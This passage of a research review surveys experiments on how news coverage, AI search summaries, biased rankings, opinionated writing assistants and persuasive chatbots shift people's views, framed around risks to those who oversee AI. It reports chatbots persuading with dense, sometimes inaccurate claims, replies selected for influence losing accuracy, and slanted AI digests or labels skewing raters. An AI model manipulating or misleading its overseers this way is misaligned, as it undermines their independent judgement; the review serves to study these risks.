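Anand and colleagues did not ask how important people thought each issue was, so their result does not count against agenda-setting. It does suggest that testing overseers' factual knowledge would be a poor way to tell whether the information they receive has changed their judgements. A reviewer could believe several false things about crime and still vote as before, or she could know all the facts and judge a system differently because one of them is on her mind.

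### Coordinated articles and the national conversation

Real news outlets seldom let researchers decide what they publish. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, recruited 48 mostly small American outlets that did. After three years of negotiation and trial runs, they conducted 35 experiments in 11 policy areas between October 2014 and March 2016. Each went as follows:

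1. The researchers picked a policy area, such as immigration, and two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news about it. They would avoid a week in which the president was due to give a speech on immigration, for example.
2. Two to five outlets agreed on a subject within that area and wrote about one article each.
3. The researchers flipped a coin to decide which of the two weeks would get the articles. The outlets published and promoted them as usual in that week and tried not to publish more than usual on the subject in the other.
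4. Software counted and classified Twitter posts about the policy area for six days in each week.

The coin flip deals with the petrol-price problem because a surprise event is equally likely to fall in the treated week or the control week. On average, the outlets published 10.7 articles on the policy area in a treated week and 7.7 in a control week, so an experiment added about three articles.

Those three articles led to 13,166 extra posts about the whole policy area over the week, equal to about 62.7% of a normal day's volume. These figures imply a normal volume of about 21,000 posts a day, so the rise over six days was roughly 10%, which is still a lot for three articles in mostly small publications. The effect was similar across population groups. Interest in the articles themselves faded quickly, with page views falling by an average of 95.7% between the first day and the sixth.

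The estimate is imprecise. Because each experiment was so expensive, King and colleagues added experiments only until the results were statistically significant. They say that a rough confidence interval would run from about zero to about twice the estimate, with most of the probability near the middle. The choice of quiet weeks may also have affected the size of the estimate, because they think media effects could be larger when an issue is already in the news.

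By the end of the week, the share of opinionated posts that agreed with the articles had also risen by about 2.3 percentage points, though this result was significant only when the researchers tested five or six days together. Both supporters and opponents posted more, but posts from supporters increased more, which can shift the share without anyone changing their mind. For instance, if 1,000 posts are evenly split and 100 more arrive, 75 of them supportive, the supportive share rises from 50% to 52.3%.

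Posting about an issue also differs from ranking it as important. Zhang's (2021) doctoral dissertation on agenda-setting distinguishes two versions of the public agenda, one measured by the importance people give issues in surveys and the other by what they post on social media. People can joke online about a subject they consider trivial, and most people who care about pensions never post about them. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence that a few articles can affect what people discuss in public, but only indirect evidence that they affect which issues people consider important. The volume of discussion can still matter for oversight. For example, a legislator's assistant who uses Twitter to gauge public concern about facial recognition would see about 10% more discussion of it in a week when three small magazines had coordinated their articles.

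### AI answers at the Washington Post

People chose the stories in the experiments on television and Twitter, but the Washington Post tested what happens when an AI system selects and summarises them. The newspaper ran the experiment on its website for 38 days in October and November 2024, and Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*. The Post assigned 37,561 readers to one of two groups the first time they searched the site. The control group of 26,639 saw an ordinary list of articles. The other 10,922 saw the same kind of list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles.

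To measure what each reader consumed, the researchers used software that sorted 370,654 articles into 58 topics. An article could belong to several topics. If 60% of it was about national politics, it added 0.6 to the reader's consumption of that topic. An AI answer counted as one item, and its topic shares were the average of those of the articles it cited. The researchers defined "shared" topics as the 14 that the most people in the control group had read about.

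| Measure | Ordinary search | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption of the 14 shared topics, items per reader | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Consumption of the other 44 topics, items per reader | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| Readers who received at least one item mainly about a shared topic | 36.9% | 55.4% |
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Ten most popular topics as a share of a reader's consumption | 40.7% | 36.7% |

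Consumption of shared topics rose by 69%, and consumption of the 44 other, less popular topics rose by 95%. Readers had more in common because they consumed more of everything, even though shared topics fell from about 50% to 46% of the total.

The effective number of topics measures how evenly a reader's consumption is spread. If pᵢ is the share that goes to topic i, then

effective number of topics = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

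Someone who divides her reading equally among four topics has an effective number of 4. If she spends 70% on one topic and 10% on each of the other three, it falls to about 2.6.

These results are evidence against the fear that AI search will confine people to a few subjects or leave them with little news in common. The experiment took place around a presidential election, but Lee and colleagues found the same pattern after excluding political topics. The proportion of readers who got AI answers varied from day to day, and the two groups differed slightly before their first search, but adjusting for this barely changed the estimates.

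The size of the effects depends on how much weight an AI answer is given relative to an article. Answers account for 98% of the rise in shared consumption, and an answer was counted whenever it appeared on the screen, whether or not anyone read it. If an answer counts as half an article, the rise is about 35% instead of 69%. Readers received only 14% more words in total. When the researchers counted only the articles that people opened, 35.1% of readers with AI answers read about a shared topic, slightly fewer than in the control group, and individual readers' range of topics did not change significantly.

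The increase in breadth is also partly a result of the method, since an answer that averages five articles will usually touch on more topics than a single article does. The size of the increase depends on how the software divides the news into topics. With a different set of 72 topics, the effective number rose by 0.32 instead of 0.97. Both increases are statistically significant, so the direction is more certain than the size.

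### Breadth of topics and slant within them

A reader can receive news on many topics and still get a slanted account of each one. Suppose two AI answers about software for screening job applicants cite the same five articles. One opens with a finding that the software unfairly rejects older applicants, while the other omits that finding and opens with the time the software saves. The main measure in the Post experiment is based only on the cited articles, so both answers would count as covering the same topics. An official who read the first answer would probably think of age discrimination when she next reviewed such a system, but she might not if she had read the second.

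Lee and colleagues make the same point about their own results, warning that answers may drop qualifications, favour some accounts or obscure disagreement. They repeated the analysis using the text of the answers and again found that consumption was broader and more shared, but sorting text by topic doesn't show what an answer stresses within a topic. They suggest experiments that keep the question and source articles the same and vary only the answer.

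The choice of sources could not vary much in this experiment either, because both groups received only articles from the Post's own archive. A general chatbot chooses among thousands of publishers, and its answers could cover more topics while relying on fewer publishers. The choice of sources seems to influence what people read next. When the page included an AI answer, the share of searches that led to a click on the ordinary results fell by 21 percentage points, while clicks on the articles the answer cited rose by 14 points.

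### When people have more information in common

People usually consider shared information good for democracy, because those who know about the same events can argue about them. It also has a drawback for a panel of overseers, because it can make their errors more alike.

Lee and colleagues measured how similar the topics were for every pair of readers in each group, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same mix). The average was 0.026 in the control group and 0.068 in the group with AI answers. Most of this difference arose because a pair scored 0 if either reader had no topics that the software could classify, and only about 60% of the control group had any, compared with 89% of those with AI answers. Adjusting for this gives averages of about 0.070 and 0.086, so among people who did receive news, similarity was roughly a fifth higher with AI answers. The overall increase was larger when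 the researchers took topics from the text of the answers instead of the cited articles, which suggests that the answers resembled one another more than their sources did.

Even a slight tendency to make the same errors limits how much a large panel can achieve. If each of n raters has a typical error of σ points, and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

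σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 10,000 raters each have a typical error of 20 points, a correlation of 0.01 between their errors raises the typical error of their average from 0.2 points to 2, and a correlation of 0.02 raises it to 2.8. These correlations are illustrative, because the experiment measured shared topics, and people who read about the same topic may not make the same mistakes about it.

Good answers could also make each rater more accurate. If they cut the typical error from 20 points to 14 while the correlation doubled from 0.01 to 0.02, the average would be no worse than before. But raters who depend on the answers would be no more accurate about a fault that the answers consistently leave out, and they would all tend to miss it.

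## Experiments with AI summaries, search rankings and writing suggestions

People often come across AI-written text while doing something else, such as looking up a health question or drafting a comment. They have little reason to be on guard, unlike someone arguing with a chatbot set up to persuade them. Researchers have studied this kind of influence by giving all participants the same task and varying the summary, the order of the search results or the suggested wording.

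### Opposite summaries of the same search results

Lee and colleagues recommend experiments that vary only the AI answer. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) report such an experiment in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. In April 2025 they recruited 2,004 US adults, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation, and gave each one of four disputed health topics: raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food.

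Everyone saw a mock page of twelve search results in random order. Four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. A control group of 396 people saw only this page. The other 1,608 also saw a 100-word summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the twelve headlines and snippets, with instructions to stress only the benefits or only the harms. For instance, the benefit summary for raw milk mentioned helpful bacteria, fewer childhood allergies and intact nutrients. The summaries contained only information that the control group could also read, and all the groups spent about the same time on the page.

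Participants then rated the product or practice on three six-point scales (for example, from harmful to beneficial), said how likely they were to use it, and gave their view on a related policy, such as restricting sales of raw milk. The table shows how far each summary shifted their answers towards the position it supported.

| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, compared with no summary | 0.25 SD | 0.27 SD |
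| Intention, compared with no summary | 0.09 SD (not significant) | 0.21 SD |
| Policy support, compared with no summary | 0.04 SD (not significant) | 0.23 SD |
| Attitude, top of the page compared with the middle | 0.10 SD (not significant) | 0.17 SD |

A shift of 0.25 SD moves the middle person to about the 60th percentile. The benefit and harm groups ended up about half an SD apart, although both were shown the same twelve results. Harm summaries seem to have affected intentions and policy support more than benefit summaries did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Placing summaries at the top of the page had a significant effect only on attitudes, when the researchers tested both kinds of summary together.

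Benefit summaries had more effect on the attitudes and intentions of people who were less familiar with the topic. Familiarity made little difference to the effect of harm summaries. People who trusted AI more also shifted more on several outcomes, including policy support after a harm summary. These patterns are less certain than the main results because participants rated their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, which could have influenced their ratings. People who trust AI may also differ from others in ways the survey did not measure.

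Xu and colleagues measured everything immediately after a single exposure, so the experiment does not show whether the effect lasts. The setup was also artificial, since participants had not chosen the question, could not click on the results and saw invented web addresses. The median participant finished the whole study in under five minutes. Someone with a real decision to make might open a few of the results, though many people shown a summary would not.

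### Biased search rankings

In 2015, before AI summaries existed, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments testing whether the order of search results alone could change opinions. The experiments involved 4,556 people in the United States and India, and Epstein and Robertson named the result the search engine manipulation effect. According to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, biased rankings shifted the preferences of 20% to 80% of undecided voters, depending on the group.

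In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the test with the 2015 British election, as part of three experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Participants read neutral biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband and said which of them they would vote for. They then used a mock search engine for up to 15 minutes and chose again. Everyone could open the same 30 real web pages. One group saw them ranked from most pro-Cameron to most pro-Miliband, a second saw the reverse order, and a third saw alternating results. The number of people choosing the candidate their rankings favoured rose by 39.0%, close to the 37.1% in the original experiment.

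These percentages measure growth in the number of people choosing a view, not a share of all participants, so they are easy to misread. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) tested a question close to oversight, whether AI is useful or dangerous, on 378 people who said they had no strong beliefs about AI. Among the 246 who got biased rankings, 124 chose the view the rankings favoured before searching and 155 chose it afterwards. That number rose by 25%, but the share of the group rose from 50% to 63%, or about 13 percentage points. The equivalent increases in number were 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for whether people choose to be gay.

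Thirteen points is still a large shift after 15 minutes of reading, but the researchers had screened out people with firm views. They also used extreme rankings that put every page on one side above every page on the other. The AI experiment dates from March 2016, when few people had used anything like today's chatbots, and officials who regulate AI now are more likely to have made up their minds.

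### Anchoring or reading one side

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too much on the first piece of information one receives. The ranking experiments don't isolate this effect. Only the order of results differs between groups, but the order also affects which pages people open. Epstein and colleagues cite a study of real searches in which 62.3% of clicks went to the first three results. A participant may therefore have come to prefer Cameron because most of the pages she read supported him, even if the first one had no special influence.

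Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, concluded that order effects may not explain the shift in users' views. Their exploratory analyses suggested an exposure effect instead, in which users adopted the view supported by most of the results they examined. The difference matters to an overseer because reading the whole file would remove a bias caused by skipping half of it, but not necessarily one caused by anchoring on what came first.

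The placement test by Xu and colleagues provides better evidence of anchoring, because the text on the page was the same wherever the summary appeared. Judging by their averages, a benefit summary moved attitudes by about 0.45 points on the six-point scale when it was at the top of the page and 0.30 points when it was in the middle. For harm summaries, the figures were about 0.53 and 0.27. Moving a summary from the top to the middle therefore removed a third to a half of its effect. Anchoring may explain less than that, because some people probably never reached the summary in the middle. Something else must explain much of the effect, such as reading one side's points twice or trusting the summary.

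*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* suggests how such trust develops. Most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and the top result is nearly always right. People learn from this to trust the top result, and they keep trusting it when a question has no single right answer. To isolate trust in the source, however, researchers have to keep the message the same and change who people think it comes from.

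### Learning a bias from an AI partner

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, did this in one of a series of experiments with 1,401 people in total. In the main task, participants saw twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The experiment had three stages:

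1. Fifty people judged 100 sets each and answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a slight bias.
2. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. It answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets.
3. Fifty new people judged 300 sets. After each judgement they saw the network's answer and could change their own.

Before working with the network, the people in the third stage answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, they did so 56.3% of the time overall and 61.4% in the last of six blocks. These figures count only their initial answers, before they saw the network's answer for that set, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying.

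Three other groups of 50 people did the same task with a different partner or a different label:

| Whose answers participants saw | What the researchers told them | "More sad" answers, first to last block | Changed their answer when the partner disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% | 33% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% to 55.3% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% | 32% |
| People | Another person | No increase (average 51.5%) | 11% |

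Participants saw human answers in both of the last two rows, so the difference between the rows reflects trust in the source. Participants deferred to the answers nearly three times as often when they thought an AI had given them. The learned bias came from both the AI label and the network's own answers, which were more slanted than people's.

Some paid raters check labels that an AI system has already suggested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an annotation experiment with 2,784 people. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from an AI when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

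Glickman and Sharot also worked out why the network exaggerated the bias. They trained it on accurate labels, switching enough to make 53% of them "more sad", and its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it gave that answer every time. A network that can't tell the sets apart makes the fewest errors by always choosing the more common label. Similarly, noisy human ratings that share a slight bias could produce a model with a stronger one. The size of the effect would not carry over directly to RLHF, because a reward model gives graded scores instead of one of two answers.

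The experiment is one of the few to follow a loop from human judgements to a trained model and back to human judgements. It completed the loop only once, because nobody retrained the network on the third group's answers. The original bias also came from how people see faces at a glance, not from anything they had read.

Two other tasks produced smaller shifts. In one, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points, and an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two had influenced them equally. In a follow-up with 50 people who used only the biased algorithm, participants' average bias was 5 points and grew over time.

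The other task used the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers requested pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, saw some of these pictures for 1.5 seconds at a time, and then repeated the task. Their choices of white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%, while a group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise. Just looking at the images, as people might in a feed, was enough to bias their choices. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long any of these effects lasted.

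### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). A third wrote unaided. The others used a GPT-3 writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. Whenever a participant paused for three-quarters of a second, the assistant suggested a continuation, which the participant could accept word by word.

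Participants who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their posts. They still did much of the writing themselves, accepting no suggestions in 63% of their sentences and taking only 11.5% whole from the assistant. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favourable assistant shifted attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

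Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with it found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. An overseer who relies on noticing bias would therefore be least protected when the bias matches her own views.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others published a larger study in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some had an assistant that favoured the tests. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who wrote unaided. If answers had a standard deviation of about 1.25 points, which is only a guess, the shift would be about 0.4 standard deviations,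 or roughly twice the earlier result.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a biased assistant shifted towards its side, while the control group did not. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of participants with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Both experiments measured only short-term effects.

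### Coming to believe what one has written

Writing with the assistants' suggestions influenced people beyond the information in them. To test whether the arguments alone could explain the effect, Williams-Ceci and colleagues gave another group a list of the AI's arguments to read before writing unaided. Dolan reports that the list had less effect than the assistant. Jakesch and colleagues' experiment also suggests that more than argument was involved, because participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas argument would probably have persuaded them gradually.

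Psychologists have several explanations for how writing could change an opinion. According to self-perception theory, people who lack a firm view infer one from their own behaviour, as in "I wrote that tests are fair, so I must think so." According to cognitive dissonance theory, people adjust their opinion to remove an uncomfortable mismatch with what they wrote. A third explanation, biased scanning, is that writing on one side makes that side's points come to mind more easily.

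About 30% of participants in the standardised testing experiment accepted no suggestions but still moved towards the AI's position, which complicates the first two explanations. They may have put its ideas into their own words, or the ideas may have affected them without appearing in the essay. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a process that could produce either result. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant determined which ideas they considered. Someone drafting a safety assessment this way could agree with every sentence and still overlook a risk that the assistant never mentioned.

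### Whether warnings helped

Warnings reduced the effect of biased search rankings but did not eliminate it. When Epstein and colleagues put a banner above the results naming the candidate the ranking favoured, the shift towards that candidate fell from 39.0% to 22.1%. When they also marked which candidate each result favoured, it fell to 13.8%. Only alternating results that favoured different candidates eliminated the shift. Without an alert, people who noticed the bias shifted further than those who did not.

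Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the writing assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift in their attitudes.

One likely reason for the difference is that the search alerts let people see which results favoured which side and look elsewhere, and they spent more time on lower-ranked pages. A writer who knows that her assistant is biased still sees only its suggestions. Williams-Ceci suspects that warnings may have to appear next to the biased suggestions as people write.

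*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports three classification experiments in which warnings made people less likely to repeat an AI's bias when they later decided alone. In the third, however, the warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions while they had the AI's help. A warning might therefore protect a reviewer's later decisions without the AI better than those she makes with its help.

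### An overseer who reads a digest

Of these designs, Xu and colleagues' is closest to the situation of an overseer who reads an AI-written digest before making a decision. Suppose an official has to vote on whether hospitals may use a diagnostic chatbot, and she has 40 submissions and a one-page AI summary of them. As in the experiment, the summary adds no facts but leaves some out, and she can read the originals. Glickman and Sharot's face task is closer to rating something after seeing an AI's suggested label, and the writing experiments are closer to drafting a reviewer's report with an AI assistant.

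The official's vote is more like the experiment's policy question than its attitude question, so the best guide is a shift of 0.04 to 0.23 SD, not 0.25 SD. Her shift could be smaller because she knows the subject and may have to defend her vote. Xu and colleagues also told their model to give only one side, while audits of real AI summaries have mostly found errors and omissions that don't all favour the same side.

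But the effect could also be larger. Participants in the experiment had all twelve results on the same page as the summary, whereas the official may never open the submissions. She may also read such digests every week. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, by the group behind the search-ranking experiments, reports that repeated exposure to content with the same bias can cause increasingly large shifts in opinion. If she then writes up her reasons with an assistant that shares the digest's slant, she will face both kinds of influence, which none of these experiments tested together.

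## Experiments on persuasion by chatbots and how long it lasts

A chatbot instructed to persuade can move people's political views by about 10 points on a 100-point scale in a ten-minute conversation. Such experiments indicate how much AI could influence an overseer under conditions that favour persuasion. They also provide the best evidence on how long the effect lasts, because researchers surveyed some participants again up to ten months later.

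### Conversation compared with a written message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statement again. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

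Some participants read a 200-word argument by the same model instead of talking with it. Conversation shifted views more than the written argument did, by 2.9 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the written argument moved people by about 7 points and conversation by a little over 10. An official who only reads an AI system's one-page argument may therefore be moved about two-thirds as much as one who converses with it.

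Giving a model information about the person it was talking to, so that it could fit its arguments to them, added only 0.4 points. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points. Later training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o, apparently of the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

### Dense claims and lower accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the models different persuasion strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or presenting many facts. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked best, shifting views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were simply told to be persuasive.

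To find out why, the researchers used GPT-4o to count the factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and had professional fact-checkers verify a sample. Across the strategies, each additional claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across the experimental conditions.

When the chatbots made more claims, the claims were often less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but for the newer version of GPT-4o the figure fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. The researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. They contained 22 claims each, compared with an average of about 6, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared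 with an average of 16%.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many facts quickly may get more of them wrong.

For one of the training methods, the researchers trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, similar to the reward models used in RLHF. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For two open models from Meta, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. These figures do not apply to standard RLHF, which rewards approval rather than changed opinions. But the result shows that selecting replies for their influence can make a chatbot less accurate even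 if nobody asks it to mislead.

### Contests with debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten UK policy issues. Participants did not know whether they were writing to a person or an AI. The table shows each shift relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

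| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain of 1.0 point in persuasiveness was not statistically significant. No individual human persuader had an estimated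 effect as large as the AI average.

The AI systems' lead over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the AI's replies were about 55 words long and delayed by 92 seconds, the estimated difference in persuasiveness was 0.0 points (95% CI −1.7 to 1.6).

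The limits cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they learned less, while their sense of being understood fell only about half as much. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive. After the researchers accounted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and people was not significant. This supports the idea that AI persuades by supplying more information, but doesn't prove it, because the limits changed length and speed together, and a slower, shorter message also gives the reader more time to think of objections.

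Participants were poor at noticing errors. The number of inaccurate claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. An overseer's impression that a conversation was informative is therefore weak evidence that it was accurate.

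### Evidence against a general information effect

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, confirm that chatbots persuade well but cast doubt on the explanation of why they do. In two experiments with 19,145 people, chatbots were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. For example, the share of people who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants rose by 13.5 percentage points with a pro-immigration video and by 20.3 points with chatbots.

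Chen and colleagues used the same instruction to provide facts and evidence as in the British experiments, but it made no difference overall. It seemed to make Claude and Grok more persuasive and clearly made GPT less so. GPT-5's persuasive effect fell from 20.4 points under a plain instruction to 11.0. Conversations that relied more on sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, while those in which the chatbot urged people to take some concrete action were the most persuasive. The causation in that last result may partly run the other way, since a chatbot may be more likely to suggest writing to a politician once someone already agrees with it.

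The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, because one comes from rating how prominent sources and numbers are and the other from counting claims. Information density explains much of AI's lead over people in the British experiments, but telling models to use more facts does not make all of them more persuasive. A developer could not rely on limiting facts alone to make its chatbot less persuasive.

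### Changing opinions and prompting action

Overseers have influence through their actions, such as signing off a system or voting for a law. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

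Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether a chatbot could get people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and opposition to facial recognition. In two experiments with 14,779 people, talking to the chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

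The conditions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but produced the smallest increase in signatures, 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies produced the largest increase, 23.7 points.

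The correlations are imprecise because there are so few conditions. A rough calculation gives a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so the experiments do not rule out a fairly strong relationship. The correlations are also across conditions rather than individual people, so they do not show that those who changed their minds failed to act.

A plausible reason for the difference is that attitudes shifted mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did. For example, a chatbot could lead a legislator who already dislikes facial recognition, but has never done anything about it, to propose a ban without changing her opinion. A survey of attitudes would miss this effect. Attitude experiments may therefore understate AI's influence on public decisions. It is unclear whether they also understate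 its influence on paid ratings, because raters have to give a rating anyway and need no encouragement to act.

### What remains after weeks and months

The main evidence on how long persuasion lasts comes from the two British research projects on attitudes. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again one month after they had talked with GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained, depending on the set of conversations.

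In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone from the contests with human persuaders. In the three experiments on policy views, 2,782 people rated the same issues again 5 to 10 months (median 10) after their conversations. Among these people, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% CI 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI systems had kept about 14% of their effect and the human persuaders about 5%.

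The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, and about three in ten participants did not return. But return rates were similar for participants who had talked to AI and those who had talked to people, and AI's lead remained after the researchers adjusted for dropout. If opinions had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, which is only a guess, the effect would have fallen from 0.4–0.5 SD to about 0.07 SD. A single persuasive conversation would then have a smaller effect after ten months than X's algorithmic feed had after seven weeks of use.

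Other kinds of persuasion fade at very different rates. In early 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign let researchers randomly choose when about $2 million of television and radio advertising would start in different parts of the state. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues tracked opinion with daily telephone polls for *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011). According to J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, television ads raised Perry's standing by 4.73 percentage points in the week they ran, but the effect the following week was −0.17 points.

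The effects of newspaper opinion articles last longer. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, randomly assigned 3,571 online workers to read one of five libertarian articles or none. The articles shifted views on their subjects by 0.28 to 0.70 standard deviations. About half of the effect remained after 10 days, and it hardly declined between then and day 30.

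Conversations about conspiracy theories seem to have the longest-lasting effects. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking with GPT-4 weakened people's belief in a conspiracy theory and that the effect had not faded two months later.

| Exposure | Time until follow-up | Share of the immediate effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Television adverts for a governor | 1 week | None detected |
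| Newspaper opinion article | 10 and 30 days | About half at both |
| Political conversation with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Conversation with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory | 2 months | No clear loss |
| Political conversation with newer AI models | 5–10 months | About 14% |
| Political conversation with a person | 5–10 months | About 5%, not distinguishable from zero |

These comparisons mix different subjects, people and measures, so they can't isolate the effect of the medium. Perry's advert mostly linked him with pride in Texas and offered little information, while the articles and chatbots gave reasons that people could remember. Changes to conspiracy beliefs may also last longer than other changes of opinion. Someone who learns that a supposed piece of evidence is false may have no reason to believe it again, whereas someone with a new opinion on taxes will keep hearing arguments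 from both sides.

### A small study of moral judgement

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, reported effects on moral judgements that persisted and even grew over two weeks. They recruited 53 people, with an average age of about 23, through the University of Hong Kong, and 47 completed the follow-up. Participants rated the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. After each rating, they spoke to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. The chatbot tried to change their judgement of four acts, and for the other four it chatted about a neutral subject, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

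The chatbot argued for leniency if a person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Among the 47 people who returned, ratings in the lenient condition fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and were 6.81 two weeks later. For 26 people who also had acts in the strict condition, those ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. The changes from the first rating were statistically significant, but the further changes during the two weeks were not, so the evidence that the effect grew over that time is weak.

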